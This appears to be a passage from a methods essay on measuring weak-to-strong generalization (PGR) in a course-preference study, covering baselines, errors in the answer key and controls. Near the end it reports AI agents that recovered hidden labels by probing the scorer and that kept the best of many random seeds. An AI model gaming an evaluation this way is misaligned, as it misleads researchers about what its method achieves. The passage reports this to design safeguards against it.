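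The average across people can be hard to beat as a predictor of one person's judgments. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split a model's predictions into a part shared by everyone and a part for each person. They tested this on two large datasets of preferences between chatbot replies. In one, where they studied 200 people who had typically made about 225 comparisons each, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For people the model had not seen before, adding a personal part based on five comparisons made predictions about 1.2 points less accurate than using the shared part alone.

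People probably disagree more about evening courses than about which chatbot reply is helpful, and the pilot drops pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. The personal part may therefore matter more in the course study, but the experimenter has to measure it by training an average-person model for each participant on the considered choices of all the others.

Suppose the scores against a perfect answer key are as follows.

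| | Matches the considered preference |
|---|---|
| Snap judgments | 65% |
| Average-person model | 72% |
| Snap-trained model | 74% |
| Comparison model | 80% |

The usual calculation gives:

PGR = (74 − 65) / (80 − 65) = 9 / 15 = 0.60

This looks like a good result. But a model that knows nothing about the student already gains 7 of those 9 points. The share of the person-specific gap that the snap-trained model closes is:

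Person-specific share = (74 − 72) / (80 − 72) = 2 / 8 = 0.25

Even that quarter is uncertain. With 4,000 independent choices, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.4 points if the snap-trained and average-person models disagree on a fifth of the pairs.

The average-person model is a hard baseline to beat because it learns from other people's considered choices, while the snap-trained model learns only from hurried ones. Training a second average-person model on other people's snap judgments would show how much of the first one's 72% comes from better labels. If the second model scored 68%, for example, better labels would account for 4 points.

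### Random errors in the answer key

These calculations assume a perfect key, but the retest put the reliability of considered choices at about 89%. If the key's errors are random and equally likely whichever course a person prefers, the earlier formula for an unreliable key becomes the following, where r is the key's reliability and m is a method's true score:

Measured score = (1 − r) + (2r − 1) × m

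The term 1 − r is the same for every score, so it disappears from any difference between two scores. Let w, s and c be the true scores of the snap judgments, the snap-trained model and the comparison model. Then:

Measured PGR = ((2r − 1) × (s − w)) / ((2r − 1) × (c − w)) = (s − w) / (c − w)

The factor 2r − 1 cancels, so the errors don't change PGR unless the key is right half the time. In that case, every method gets the same score and PGR's denominator is zero.

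With r at 89%, the three scores fall from 65%, 74% and 80% to about 61.7%, 68.7% and 73.4%. PGR is still 0.60 (7.0 / 11.7) because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. The person-specific share stays at 0.25 for the same reason.

Random errors make PGR less precise. With 4,000 test choices, they widen the margin of error from about 0.11 to about 0.15, if all the choices and the three scores vary independently. The experimenter would need nearly twice as many test choices to offset this.

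Random mistakes in the test labels can't by themselves explain the low PGR for chatbot preferences in 2023, because they would have shrunk its numerator and denominator by the same factor. Mistakes in the training labels could still have contributed, since they affect what the models learn.

### Errors that the snap judgments and the key share

The cancellation fails if the snap judgments and the key tend to be wrong about the same pairs. This is likely in the course study, because the same person supplies both. A student may repeat her first choice a week later because she remembers making it. She may also be drawn to an exciting title both times, even after reading the course page.

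If the errors were independent, the snap judgment and the key would both be wrong in about 4% of pairs (35% × 11%). If both are wrong in 6% instead, the snap judgments' score rises from 61.7% to 66%, because two wrong answers always match, even though the snap judgments are no more accurate. PGR changes too, and whether it rises or falls depends on whether the models share the errors.

| What shares the key's errors | Snap judgments | Snap-trained model | Comparison model | PGR |
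|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 68.7% | 73.4% | 0.60 |
| Snap judgments | 66.0% | 68.7% | 73.4% | 0.36 |
| Snap judgments and the snap-trained model | 66.0% | 73.0% | 73.4% | 0.95 |
| Snap judgments and both models | 66.0% | 73.0% | 77.7% | 0.60 |

In every row, the true scores are 65%, 74% and 80%, and the true PGR is 0.60. In the second row, the snap-trained model seems to have recovered little, because the key marks as correct some mistakes in the snap judgments that the model avoids. In the third row, the model copies those mistakes and gains the same 4.3 points, so it appears to have nearly reached the ceiling.

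The last row is plausible because the comparison model learns from considered choices, which contain the same kind of errors. PGR happens to be right again, but all three scores are inflated. An experimenter who saw only the scores and the PGR could not tell which row applied.

### Controls for the course study

Making a snap judgment may change a participant's later considered choice, which would be one source of shared errors. The experimenter can test for this by asking only for the considered choice on a random half of each participant's test pairs. Suppose the snap-trained model matches 73.0% of the considered choices that followed a snap judgment and 68.7% of those that didn't. With 2,000 choices of each kind, the margin of error on this 4.3-point gap is about 2.8 points, so making a snap judgment probably changed some of the later choices. This test won't detect the appeal of an exciting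 title, which would affect both halves equally.

The cards from the calibration pilot can help detect errors shared by the snap judgment and the considered choice. The experimenter knows the right answers, so he or she can count how often both are wrong. If this happens much more often than the product of the two error rates, the procedure produces shared errors. The rate may be different when people choose for themselves.

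Cards can also show whether 20 choices are enough to learn from. If the comparison model can't predict a participant's choices even when a card determines them, its failure to find a personal preference elsewhere is weak evidence that there isn't one. Eldagla and colleagues ran a similar check by adding an artificial preference to one of their real datasets. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so their method could find a strong personal preference. They note that it might still miss weaker preferences, or ones that take a different form in the data.

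They also predicted each person's choices using the personal part fitted to somebody else. For 60 invented people with clearly different tastes, a person's own version was about 40 percentage points more accurate than another person's, but in the two real datasets the difference was about zero. The course study should make the same comparison. If another person's snap judgments predict a student's considered choices as well as her own do, the model has learned nothing specific to her.

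An untrained copy of the strong model should make predictions too. In the chess experiment, some models trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than copies with no such training. If the untrained copy matches 73% of considered choices in the course study, training on the snap judgments has added almost nothing to what the model could already predict.

AI agents, like people, may not see the considered choices while they are still adjusting the method. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from their agents' workspaces but let them submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR rose. Others trained many versions of a model with different random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was around ten in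 hundreds of hours of work.

The course study should develop its method on a separate pilot group of 100 people, then score the final version once on the 400 main participants. It must also use the pilot group to decide when to stop training. Otherwise, it would repeat the "cheating" that helped raise PGR on chatbot preferences in 2023.
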